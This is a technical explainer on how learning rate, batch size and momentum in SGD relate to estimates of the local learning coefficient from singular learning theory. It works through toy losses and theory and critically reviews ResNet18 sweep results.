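# How learning rate, batch size and momentum affect the estimated local learning coefficient of networks trained by SGD

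## The local learning coefficient, its estimator and the noise in SGD

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, often millions of them, until the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples, is small. Near the values where training stops, the parameters can usually change in many directions with little or no change in loss. Mathematicians call a solution with a lot of this freedom degenerate. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this degeneracy, and a lower LLC means a more degenerate solution.

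Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples and takes a step downhill. A different batch would give a slightly different slope, so the path is noisy. Three settings control the amount of noise: the learning rate (the length of the step), the batch size, and the momentum (how much of its earlier motion each step retains). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, trained the image classifier ResNet18 at several values of each setting and reported lower LLC estimates for the noisier ones. Testing the claim that more noise gives a lower estimate requires defining both "noise" and "estimate".

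### Volume near a solution

Take a local minimum w* of the loss L, and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and the LLC is the rate at which it does so. The general law comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter values can produce the same function. Lau and colleagues apply it to the neighbourhood of a single solution:

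V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)  as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which matters little because the logarithm changes so slowly. When m = 1, making the tolerance ten times stricter divides the volume by 10^λ. In terms of information, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region after halving an already small tolerance. Strictly, L is the loss averaged over the whole distribution the examples come from, but the training loss has to be used in its place.

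Two losses, each with two parameters, illustrate the definition. For w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so the LLC at the origin is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross around them. Within the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, integration gives this region an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so the LLC at the origin is 1/4. When ε drops from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 10,000, while the cross's area shrinks from about 0.76 to about 0.08, a factor of slightly less than 10.

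The LLC depends on where it is measured, even in this small example. At the point (0, ½), which is also a zero-loss solution of w₁²w₂⁴, the loss nearby is roughly w₁²/16. Only changes in w₁ raise the loss there, so the area with loss below ε scales as ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. Two networks with the same loss, even two on the same connected set of solutions, can therefore differ in LLC.

Parameter count doesn't capture these differences, since both losses have two parameters. Curvature does better, but it is not the same as the local learning coefficient. The standard way to describe curvature is with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along the principal directions.

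| Loss | Half the parameter count | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | LLC at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 100w₁² + 100w₂² | 1 | 200, 200 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/4 |

The two bowls have the same LLC, although their curvatures differ by a factor of 100. The last two losses have different LLCs, although both Hessians are zero at the minimum. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the general reason. At a minimum whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, the volume is proportional to |det H|^(−1/2) · ε^(d/2), where H is the Hessian and d is the number of parameters. Curvature changes only the constant factor, so the LLC, which is the exponent of ε, is d/2 at every such minimum. At a degenerate minimum, the determinant is zero, so the formula no longer applies and the LLC can be less than d/2. *Math for AI Safety*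 (Levine, 2026) notes that it is always less than d/2 when the set of optimal parameters has positive dimension.

This also explains why a change of coordinates can alter curvature but not the LLC. If the new parameters are a smooth, smoothly invertible function of the old ones, the map stretches small volumes near w* by a factor that stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. The new volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε), so the exponent is the same. Curvature does depend on the coordinates. For example, measuring w₁ in units ten times smaller divides the second derivative with respect to w₁ by a hundred. In networks with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs), rescaling the weights of neighbouring layers in compensating ways changes the Hessian but not the function or the LLC. However, the proof that the LLC is invariant needs the limit ε → 0. The volume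 at a particular ε can change with the coordinates, so an estimate made at finite resolution may change too. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, recovered the invariance in their estimates only with suitable preconditioning, which means giving the sampler different step sizes in different directions.

### From volume to an estimate

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, and exact formulas for the LLC exist only for a few families of models. The practical method perturbs the parameters at random around w* and records how much the loss rises:

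λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

Here n is the number of training examples, L is now the average loss on them, and β is an inverse temperature, which Lau and colleagues set to 1/log n (natural logarithm). The symbol E stands for an average over parameters w drawn from the localized distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

The first term in the exponent makes high-loss parameters exponentially rare. The second pulls w toward w* like a spring with stiffness γ, which is called the localization strength. This second term replaces the hard-edged ball in the definition, which would be awkward to sample from.

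We can recover the volume exponent λ from the average rise in loss. If we ignore the spring and assume V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, then the amount r by which the loss at a random draw exceeds the minimum has a density proportional to r^(λ−1)·exp(−nβr). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. For the round bowl, the average rise is 1/(nβ). For w₁²w₂⁴, it is approximately a quarter of that, because so many of the random displacements barely raise the loss.

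Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs with 50,000 training images. The logarithm of 50,000 is about 10.82, so β is about 0.092 and nβ is about 4,621. An average rise in loss of 0.01 therefore gives an LLC estimate of about 46, and an error of 0.001 in either of the two losses changes the estimate by about 4.6.

The choice β = 1/log n comes from a theorem of Watanabe's, under which the estimator is asymptotically unbiased. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing nβ in practice. A larger value keeps the samples closer to w* and lowers the bias, but the sampler moves less and its average becomes more variable. If nβ is too small, the samples can cross into another basin, and the estimate is no longer local.

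To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that starts at w* and repeats the update

Δw = (s/2) · [ −nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + √s · ξ

The step size is s. The vector ∇L_batch(w) is the gradient of the average loss on a random batch, so the first term in the brackets pushes w downhill, and the second is the spring. The last term is noise that the sampler adds on purpose, with ξ a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. One run of this walk is called a chain. The chain starts at the bottom, where the loss is L(w*), and the loss rises before levelling off. The estimate uses only samples taken after the loss has levelled off, and it comes out too low if the chain is stopped too early.

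SGLD closely resembles the training algorithm, so the two are easy to confuse. The sampler has its own step size and batch size, which the experimenter chooses separately from the learning rate and batch size used to train the network.

Watanabe's theorem applies to an exact average over a bounded neighbourhood, whereas SGLD approximates the average and replaces the boundary with a spring-like pull towards the centre. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing convergence proofs for SGLD rest on assumptions that degenerate losses tend to violate, so the case for the estimator rests on experiments. These support it fairly well where its accuracy can be checked. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses full gradients, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units, and got nearly the same estimates from both for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. In deep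 linear networks, which are products of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, the true learning coefficient is known from theory. Lau and colleagues recovered it closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at solutions found by SGD. For ResNet18 the true value is unknown, so they treat the estimates as meaningful relative to one another, between networks that differ in only one setting.

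### Where the noise comes from

Write g for the gradient of the loss on the current batch. SGD with momentum keeps a decaying sum v of past gradients and moves against it:

v ← μv + g,  w ← w − ηv

The learning rate is η and the momentum is μ, where 0 ≤ μ < 1. Setting μ = 0 gives plain SGD. Gradient noise is the difference between g and the gradient on all the data. It averages to zero, and its variance is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the typical size of the noise.

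The learning rate affects how much gradient noise moves the parameters, though not the noise at a given point. Over k steps of plain SGD with a nearly constant true gradient, the systematic movement is proportional to kη. The random movement has variance proportional to kη²/B, because errors from different batches are independent and their variances add. If T = kη is held fixed, the systematic movement stays the same and the variance is proportional to Tη/B. Doubling the learning rate therefore produces the same systematic movement in half the steps, but with twice the variance.

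Momentum makes each gradient act repeatedly. It moves the parameters by η times itself at once, by ημ times itself at the next step, then by ημ², and so on, for a total of η/(1 − μ). This total is the effective learning rate. At μ = 0.9 it is ten times the nominal one. Putting it in place of η gives a one-number summary of optimizer noise:

noise scale = η / ( B(1 − μ) )

Smith and Le (2017) derived this expression in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* by treating SGD as the discrete version of a differential equation with random forcing. Their version also includes the size of the training set as a factor, which cancels when comparing runs on the same data. Measurements on simple models agree with the formula. In deep linear networks, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the peak random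 spread along each learned component grows roughly linearly with the learning rate and with 1/B.

Momentum averages over past gradients, which smooths each step but removes almost none of the noise that accumulates over many steps. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small calculation. It compares SGD with and without momentum at the same effective learning rate, assuming a constant true gradient and independent Gaussian errors. The variance of a single step is smaller with momentum by a factor of (1 − μ)/(1 + μ), or about 1/19 at μ = 0.9. But successive steps share most of their errors, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. After 1,000 steps at μ = 0.9, the variance of the position is within one percent of that of plain SGD.

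The effect of momentum on the noise also depends on how the update is written. In the first form, higher momentum means more noise when the learning rate is held fixed. Some authors, including Wang and colleagues, instead write the update as v ← μv + (1 − μ)g. The effective learning rate is then η, and raising the momentum at fixed η adds no noise to leading order.

Two runs with different settings can have the same noise scale. Plain SGD with learning rate 0.1 and batch size 100 has a noise scale of 0.1/100 = 0.001. SGD with learning rate 0.02, batch size 200 and momentum 0.9 has an effective learning rate of 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, so its noise scale is also 0.2/200 = 0.001. On 50,000 images, one pass through the data takes 500 steps in the plain run and 250 in the run with momentum. Steps times effective learning rate is 50 in both cases, so by this measure the runs have gone equally far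 after the same number of passes, but the run with momentum has gone twice as far after the same number of steps.

*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) gives three conditions for expecting two runs with the same noise scale, like these, to end in statistically similar places. The effective learning rate must be far below 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the value beyond which gradient descent on a quadratic bowl diverges. The errors of individual examples must not be heavy-tailed, and the runs must make the same number of passes through the data. In the paper's tests of a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the learning rate tuned separately at each batch size, SGD with and without momentum reached the same test accuracy up to a batch size of about 512 and different accuracies above it. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales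 SGD* (2025) reports a similar match in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. Runs at several momentum values had much the same loss curves when their effective learning rates were equal, particularly after the early phase of training. The noise scale also doesn't capture the direction of gradient noise, which is stronger along some parameters than others, in a pattern that changes as the parameters move.

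### What a comparison of endpoints can answer

The LLC is defined at a point in parameter space, so comparing training runs requires choosing one point from each. The obvious choice is the endpoint, a run's final parameters. Midway through training, a run with a high learning rate has usually learned more than a run with a low one, so a difference in LLC would partly reflect how much each has learned. The comparison is fairer late in training, when all the runs fit the data about equally well.

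SGD at a constant learning rate never quite settles. *Learning the identity* (2026) describes two-layer networks trained at nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. In all nine, the weights approached the predicted solution and then kept fluctuating around it, with smaller fluctuations at smaller learning rates and larger batch sizes. The definition of the LLC requires a minimum, so the true LLC of an endpoint has to mean the LLC at the bottom of the basin that contains it. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, argues that the usual formula, applied away from a minimum, gives only a response that depends on the scale of the probe, not an LLC estimate.

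The claim that more noise gives a lower estimate combines separate questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the estimate falls as the noise rises. Repeated training runs with a fixed sampling procedure can answer this for a given network. Another is whether the true LLC falls. The estimate could fall even if the true LLC doesn't, for instance because a noisier run ends at a loss further above the minimum of its basin, or because the same sampler setting suits some endpoints better than others.

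Even a real fall in the LLC would not show that gradient noise caused it, because the training settings change more than the noise. At a fixed number of steps, doubling the learning rate doubles the noise scale but also takes training about twice as far. It also changes which basins are stable, and would do so even without gradient noise. Raising the momentum has the same side effects because it raises the effective learning rate. Batch size is the cleanest of the three controls because, at a fixed learning rate and number of steps, changing it alters the noise but leaves the average step the same to first order. Singular learning theory shows that Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low LLC, but whether gradient descent selects its solutions in the same way is, as Levine puts it, "a central open question".

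## What theory and small solvable models predict

The usual argument that noisier training ends at a lower LLC treats gradient noise as thermal noise. In statistical physics, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, and it falls more slowly at higher temperatures. If SGD behaves the same way, with loss in place of energy, a long run visits the parameters w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where a smaller nβ means a higher temperature. The distribution behind the LLC estimate contains the same factor, but the experimenter chooses nβ for the sampler, whereas the nβ of the training run depends on the learning rate, batch size and momentum.

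### Noise as temperature

To compare two basins, we need the total probability in each. Suppose the lowest loss in a basin is L₀ and the volume law is V(ε) = cε^λ. As in the derivation of the estimator, parameters whose loss exceeds L₀ by r contribute in proportion to r^(λ−1)·exp(−nβ(L₀ + r)). Integrating over r gives the weight of the basin:

weight = K · exp(−nβL₀) · (nβ)^(−λ)

The constant K combines c and a factor that depends only on λ. If we ignore K, the negative logarithm of the weight is nβL₀ + λ·log(nβ). The basin with the lower value holds more of the probability.

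Compare basin A with basin B, whose loss is 0.001 higher and whose LLC is 50 lower:

| nβ | Extra cost of B's higher loss | Extra cost of A's higher LLC | Heavier basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 691 | A |
| 10⁵ | 100 | 576 | B |

The loss and LLC terms balance at an nβ of about 671,000. Raising the temperature tenfold divides the loss term by ten but reduces the LLC term by only a sixth, because the LLC term depends on the logarithm of nβ.

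The same reasoning applies to any number of basins. Dividing nβL₀ + λ log(nβ) by log(nβ) shows that the basin with the most posterior weight minimizes λ + sL₀, where s = nβ/log(nβ). When nβ is above about 3, raising the temperature lowers s, so differences in loss matter less relative to differences in LLC. The predicted LLC therefore stays the same or drops in steps as the temperature rises.

This prediction depends on the loss gap. If two basins have the same lowest loss, the odds in favour of the one with the lower LLC are (nβ)^Δλ to one, where Δλ is the LLC gap. For a gap of 50, heating from nβ = 10⁶ to nβ = 10⁵ reduces the odds from 10³⁰⁰ to one to 10²⁵⁰ to one, so the basin with the lower LLC remains overwhelmingly favoured. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their basins may barely differ in loss. In that case, equilibrium theory gives no reason to expect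 the LLC to fall as the noise rises.

Converting the training settings into a temperature requires the further assumption that gradient noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and at every point. Under that assumption, a calculation in the discussion under Ege Erdil's blog post *My impression of singular learning theory* gives nβ = 2B/(ησ²), where σ² is the variance of one example's gradient with respect to one parameter. With the effective learning rate in place of η, nβ is 2/σ² divided by the noise scale. If σ² is 0.002, raising the noise scale from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers nβ from 10⁶ to 10⁵, which would shift the balance in the example from basin A to basin B.

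The same calculation also derives the best learning rate for a language model by requiring SGD to match a Bayesian update on the whole dataset. The commenter who did the calculation called the result "a pretty bad prediction" and suspected that the theory leaves out something important.

The constant K is one candidate. In a basin with no zero curvatures, K is proportional to |det H|^(−1/2). If one basin curves a hundred times more sharply than another along 100 directions, this factor adds 230 to its free energy, 40% of what the LLC gap contributes at nβ = 10⁵. K matters less as nβ grows, but nβ is finite in a real training run. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives an example where the approximation seems to fail even for Bayesian learning. The example is networks that learn modular addition, for which a different method, mean field theory, makes exact predictions that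 experiments confirm.

In the formula from *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, the covariance of the gradient noise depends on w. According to *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, conventional SGD settles into a state with persistent currents, meaning that the parameters keep circulating. The shape of this state depends sensitively on the details of training. A system at a single temperature has no such currents, so the formula for the basin's weight is at best an approximation for SGD.

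### Whether anything draws SGD to singular points

Even a correct formula for the equilibrium would not explain how a training run gets there. In the discussion of Erdil's post, one commenter could see why broad basins would attract SGD but knew of no mechanism that would draw it to singular points, where the set of solutions crosses itself. An example is the origin for the loss w₁²w₂², where the two zero-loss axes meet. Erdil replied that the factor exp(−nβL) already accounts for the geometry, because so many near-optimal parameters surround a singular point. Erdil accepted that the worst singularities dominate the equilibrium but doubted that this leads to new predictions about neural networks.

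For w₁²w₂², low-loss points do crowd around the singular point, but only weakly. Within the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, the smaller square from −0.1 to 0.1 takes up 1% of the area. It contains 55% of the area with loss below 10⁻⁸ and 76% of the area with loss below 10⁻¹⁶. The LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the axes, including the crossing, where only the multiplicity differs. Erdil also assumes that training lasts long enough to reach equilibrium, so the reply doesn't really supply the missing mechanism.

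Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies an idealized SGD in which the parameters move down the gradient with random noise of equal strength in every direction. At a small learning rate, they stay close to the set of zero-loss solutions but can still move along it.

On the loss w₁²w₂⁴, gradient noise drives SGD towards a lower LLC. The LLC is 1/2 along the w₂-axis and 1/4 along the w₁-axis. In a run that starts on the w₂-axis at w₂ = 0.5, the noise makes w₁ fluctuate around zero, which raises the loss. The increase is smaller when w₂ is smaller, so the gradient also pushes w₂ towards zero. If time is scaled so that the noise has variance 2 per unit time, the average push is −2/w₂. It is −4 at the starting point and −20 at w₂ = 0.1, and it grows fast enough to guarantee that the path reaches the origin. The path then moves along the w₁-axis,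 where the LLC is lower, and never returns to the w₂-axis.

Larsson extends this picture to general losses by dividing the zero-loss set into strata, each with a constant LLC and multiplicity. Larsson describes a candidate motion on each stratum but doesn't prove that the full process converges to it. The motion can pass only to more singular strata, and the step from one stratum to the next remains heuristic. The theory requires a real-analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near every point), which excludes ReLU networks. It also requires noise of equal strength in all directions, which real SGD doesn't have.

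In this model, noise mainly controls the speed of the drift. The push of −2/w₂ doesn't depend on the temperature, but it acts in a rescaled time, one unit of which takes 2B/(η²σ²) training steps. If the product of learning rate and number of steps is fixed, the total rescaled time is proportional to η/B, the noise scale without momentum. Noisier runs therefore drift further in the same amount of training, which is a reason to expect them to end at a lower LLC even when all the solutions have the same loss.

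Real gradient noise can also determine where a run ends up. If setting a weight to zero switches off a neuron, the noise may shrink in proportion to the weight near zero. Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by 1 + ηa + ηξ, where a > 0 is the rate at which the true gradient enlarges the weight and ξ is random with mean zero and variance v/B. The logarithm of the weight then changes by about ηa − η²v/(2B) per step on average, so the weight grows if a is greater than (v/2)·(η/B) and shrinks towards zero if a is smaller. With v = 40 and a = 0.01, it grows at a noise scale η/B of 0.0001 and shrinks towards zero at 0.001.

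*Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a lecture at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, reports a collapse of this kind in deep networks. Noise draws them towards simpler subnetworks with many dead or redundant neurons, and the speaker suggests this is one reason long early training at a large learning rate helps. When a neuron's output is zero, some of the weights attached to it can change without affecting the loss, so collapse should lower the LLC.

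Noise can also make the optimizer behave as if a region were degenerate when it isn't. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) describes "pseudo-singularities", regions where changes to the parameters affect the loss by less than the noise floor. The learning rate, the batch size and possibly the momentum set that floor. For example, the loss w₁² + 10⁻⁸w₂², with both parameters between −1 and 1, has an LLC of 1 at the origin. But for loss tolerances ε well above 10⁻⁸, w₂ can move freely and the volume within tolerance shrinks as ε^(1/2), as if the LLC were 1/2. More noise would make more directions effectively flat for the optimizer without changing the true LLC.

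### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) starts from how far the weights travel during training. In ordinary Brownian motion, the distance a particle covers grows with time t as t^(1/2). Late in training, network weights often spread more slowly, like a particle that keeps running into dead ends in a sponge. In the model, the low-loss region corresponds to the sponge, and the LLC acts as its fractal dimension, which describes how its volume scales with size. The spectral dimension d_s describes how much of that volume SGD can reach, so that the volume visited by time t grows as t^(d_s/2).

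Near a critical point, where the gradient vanishes, the distance travelled then follows

distance ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

For example, if d_s and λ are both 10, the motion is ordinary, and doubling the distance takes four times as long. If λ is 20 instead, it takes sixteen times as long.

Within a region where the LLC is roughly constant, the theory predicts a steady-state distribution proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ multiplies the gradient in the equation of motion and D is an effective diffusion coefficient that depends on λ and d_s. Up to the choice of prior, this is the Bayesian posterior with its likelihood raised to a power, so D acts as a temperature. Compared with the posterior, SGD puts more probability on the areas it can reach easily.

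The derivation assumes batches large enough that gradient noise doesn't dominate the motion. It treats training as continuous in time, which requires small steps, and it needs a "reasonable" learning rate so that one number can represent diffusion that varies by direction. In the 2026 conference version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to vanilla SGD and to a steady state "if it exists".

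These assumptions make the theory hard to apply to a sweep over noise. The theory excludes small batches, which produce the most noise, and its formula for D contains neither the batch size nor the momentum. The steady state applies only within a region of nearly constant LLC, so it doesn't predict which of two regions with different LLCs a run will end up in.

In one of the paper's results, the time a run takes to pass through a small region is proportional to ε^λ/D for a fixed small tolerance ε, so other things being equal, the run stays longer where the LLC λ is lower. Runs might therefore accumulate at low-LLC solutions because they are slow to leave. But if more noise raises D by the same factor everywhere, it shortens every stay by that factor, and the ratio of times spent in different regions stays the same.

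### Toy losses with known degeneracy

When a model has one or two parameters, one can compute the LLC of every solution exactly and compare it with where SGD goes. Corlouer and Macé's *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* does this for models that multiply the input by a polynomial Q(w). The targets are pure noise, so the best model outputs zero, and the loss is Q(w)² up to scaling and a constant.

The LLC values in the post are twice the volume exponent. For w₁^(2k₁)w₂^(2k₂), Corlouer and Macé define the LLC as the smaller of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂, whereas the volume definition gives the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂). A factor of two can't change which of two solutions is more degenerate. However, neither version of the formula applies at the origin of their two-parameter losses, which contain the factor (w₁² + w₂²)². Computing the volumes directly gives these values:

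| Loss | Less degenerate solution | More degenerate solution | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + a)²(w − a)⁴ | −a, LLC 1/2 | a, LLC 1/4 | Almost all runs ended near a |
| (w + a)⁴(w − a)⁶ | −a, LLC 1/4 | a, LLC 1/6 | No run crossed from −a to a |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | line w₁ = 0, LLC 1/2 | origin, LLC 1/3 | Runs moved along the line towards the origin, ever more slowly |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | line w₁ = 0, LLC 1/4 | origin, LLC 1/4, multiplicity 2 | Runs stayed where they were on the line |

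Corlouer and Macé attribute the results to the shape of the noise. At a zero-loss point, every example's gradient is a random multiple of ∇Q, so the noise covariance is proportional to ∇Q∇Qᵀ. The Hessian of Q² there is 2∇Q∇Qᵀ, so the noise vanishes in exactly the directions where the curvature is zero.

For (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², the loss still has curvature in the w₁ direction on the line. Noise moves a run off the line, and the gradient there pushes it towards the origin, much as in Larsson's model. For (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, the loss has no curvature on the line, so there is no noise and a run that reaches the line stops. Larsson's equal kicks would keep such a run moving, so the mechanism depends on a kind of noise that SGD lacks in this example.

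Corlouer and Macé present the stuck runs as SGD failing to reach the most degenerate point. But by the volume definition, the line and the origin have the same LLC, and the origin is favoured only by a logarithmic factor, so these runs don't show SGD stopping at a higher LLC when a lower one was available. SGD did do this on the loss (w + a)⁴(w − a)⁶. Runs that started near −a, where the LLC is 1/4, stayed there with or without momentum, although the LLC is 1/6 at a, across a barrier. The Bayesian posterior, by contrast, eventually concentrates at a.

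The crossings for (w + a)²(w − a)⁴ may not support the temperature argument, because the learning rate was close to or above the limit at which gradient descent becomes unstable in the sharper basin even without noise. Corlouer and Macé ran 10,000 trajectories of 500 steps with a = 1.8, batch size 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, and the share of runs left in that basin fell exponentially. The curvature at its minimum, w = −1.8, is 2 × 3.6⁴, or about 336, which puts the limit at 2/336, or about 0.006. The post also writes the batch loss with an extra factor of one half, which would raise the limit to 0.012.

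Step size may therefore explain the crossings better than temperature does. In a further sweep, runs escaped only above a learning rate of about 0.007 and only when the basin was sharp enough. Batch size had a comparatively small effect, but if temperature were the cause, halving the batch size should have mattered as much as doubling the learning rate.

### Linear networks and small nonlinear ones

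In deep linear networks, which are closer to practice, gradient noise seems to affect how fast the network learns more than what it learns. When its initial weights are small, such a network learns its target matrix one component at a time, starting with the largest. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* finds the same order with and without gradient noise, although SGD takes longer to learn each component. After a fixed number of steps, a network trained with noise may therefore look simpler only because it has learned fewer components.

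Once a component has been learned, gradient noise vanishes as the network fits the labels if they contain no errors, and in theory SGD ends at the same component strength as gradient descent. If the labels contain random errors of variance σ_q², the strength keeps fluctuating, with a variance of about (η/B)·σ_q²·s in a two-layer network, where s is the target strength. The centre of these fluctuations barely changes as η/B rises. The two-layer networks in *Learning the identity* likewise reached the same solution at all nine settings, and only the fluctuations differed.

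Other results conflict on whether noise has a lasting effect. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites Wang and Jacot (2023), who found that SGD noise in deep linear networks can't carry the weights from a lower rank back to a higher one, so any move to a simpler solution would last. It also cites Vyas and colleagues (2024), who trained convolutional networks and transformers on a stream of fresh data and found that switching from high to low noise partway through led to the same solution as low noise throughout. If this also holds for the LLC, a sweep under those conditions should find little lasting difference once the noise has been reduced.

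### Predictions for a sweep

A sweep trains the same network repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. If the temperature argument is right and the estimates track the true LLC, the estimates should never rise as the noise increases, whichever setting is changed to increase it. They may fall in steps, staying flat while the same basin remains the most probable. At equilibrium, a drop in LLC should come with a slightly higher loss at the bottom of the basin, because more noise favors basins with more volume even if they fit the data slightly less well. A drop with no change in that loss would suggest faster drift along the solution set or the collapse of neurons.

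Runs with the same noise scale should have the same LLC if the product of effective learning rate and number of steps is also the same. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps should leave the LLC unchanged. If the learning rate instead has a larger effect than the batch size, that would suggest that large steps make sharp basins unstable, as they may have done in the toy model.

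Momentum should matter only through the effective learning rate. Raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 at a fixed learning rate should have the same effect as raising the learning rate tenfold without momentum. Making the same change in momentum while cutting the learning rate tenfold should leave the LLC unchanged. With equal amounts of training, the estimates from all three sweeps should therefore fall on a single curve when plotted against the noise scale.

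## Sweeps of learning rate, batch size and momentum on ResNet18

The main test of these predictions is a set of three sweeps in which Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, varying only the learning rate, batch size or momentum in each. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), the first version of their paper, compared two optimizers on handwritten digits. Lau and colleagues added the sweeps in a September 2024 revision and presented the revised paper at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

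| Sweep | Values | Held fixed | Steps | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | 307 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | 32 to 2,048 |
| Momentum | 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | 205 |

Each of the 22 settings has five runs, which differ in initial weights, training path and the sampler's random draws but share the same split into training and test images. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps in the learning-rate and momentum sweeps and every 2,500 steps in the batch-size sweep, for a total of about 3,000 estimates. They used the same sampler settings throughout each sweep and manually removed the few cases where the sampler diverged or returned a negative estimate.

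### Results

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum, which all increase the noise in SGD, were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so training loss alone was not enough to distinguish the settings.

Lau and colleagues plot the results over the course of training but don't tabulate the final values. The table below lists the lowest and highest marks on the axes of their plots, which give the approximate scale, and the range of noise scales in each sweep. It includes two more sweeps, in which they varied the learning rate and batch size again with momentum fixed at 0.9.

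| Sweep | Noise scale (×10⁻⁵) | LLC estimate | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, no momentum | 1 to 39 | 2,000 to 8,000 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Batch size, no momentum | 1 to 63 | 0 to 8,000 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0 to 1.25 |
| Momentum | 10 to 98 | 1,000 to 7,000 | 0.65 to 0.775 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Learning rate, momentum 0.9 | 10 to 391 | 0 to 6,000 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.3 |
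| Batch size, momentum 0.9 | 10 to 625 | 0 to 6,000 | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.5 |

These ranges cover every setting and checkpoint, not just the end of training, so they allow only a rough comparison. The first two sweeps include the lowest noise scales, and their LLC axes reach 8,000. The other three start at a noise scale ten times higher, and their axes end below 8,000. This difference is consistent with a single curve of LLC estimate against noise scale, but it could have other causes, because the highest estimates may come from the middle of a run.

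Lau and colleagues report that the repeats with momentum 0.9 support very similar conclusions, even though they reach much noisier training. At a learning rate of 0.2, momentum of 0.9 gives an effective learning rate of 2. The noise scale is a less reliable summary there, since it requires the effective learning rate to be far below 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. That eigenvalue would therefore have to be far below 1.

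The estimates also correspond to large increases in loss. With nβ at about 4,621, an estimate of 8,000 means that the sampler raised the average loss by 1.73. A classifier that gives each of the ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so by the end of the chain the sampled networks have lost much of what the trained network had learned. Even an estimate of 2,000 corresponds to a rise of 0.43. The LLC is defined by how the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, whereas these estimates depend on the shape of the loss well above the bottom of the basin. The sweeps therefore show that noisier training leads to networks whose loss rises less under this perturbation, but they do not directly show that the LLC is lower.

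### How firm the order is

The direction of the trend is better established than the order of neighbouring settings. Lau and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but they report no rank correlation and no test of the differences between neighbouring settings. If learning rate had no effect, the average estimates for five learning rates would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 120. For seven batch sizes, the chance would be one in 5,040. A complete ordering would therefore be good evidence of a trend even if every neighbouring pair had overlapping intervals.

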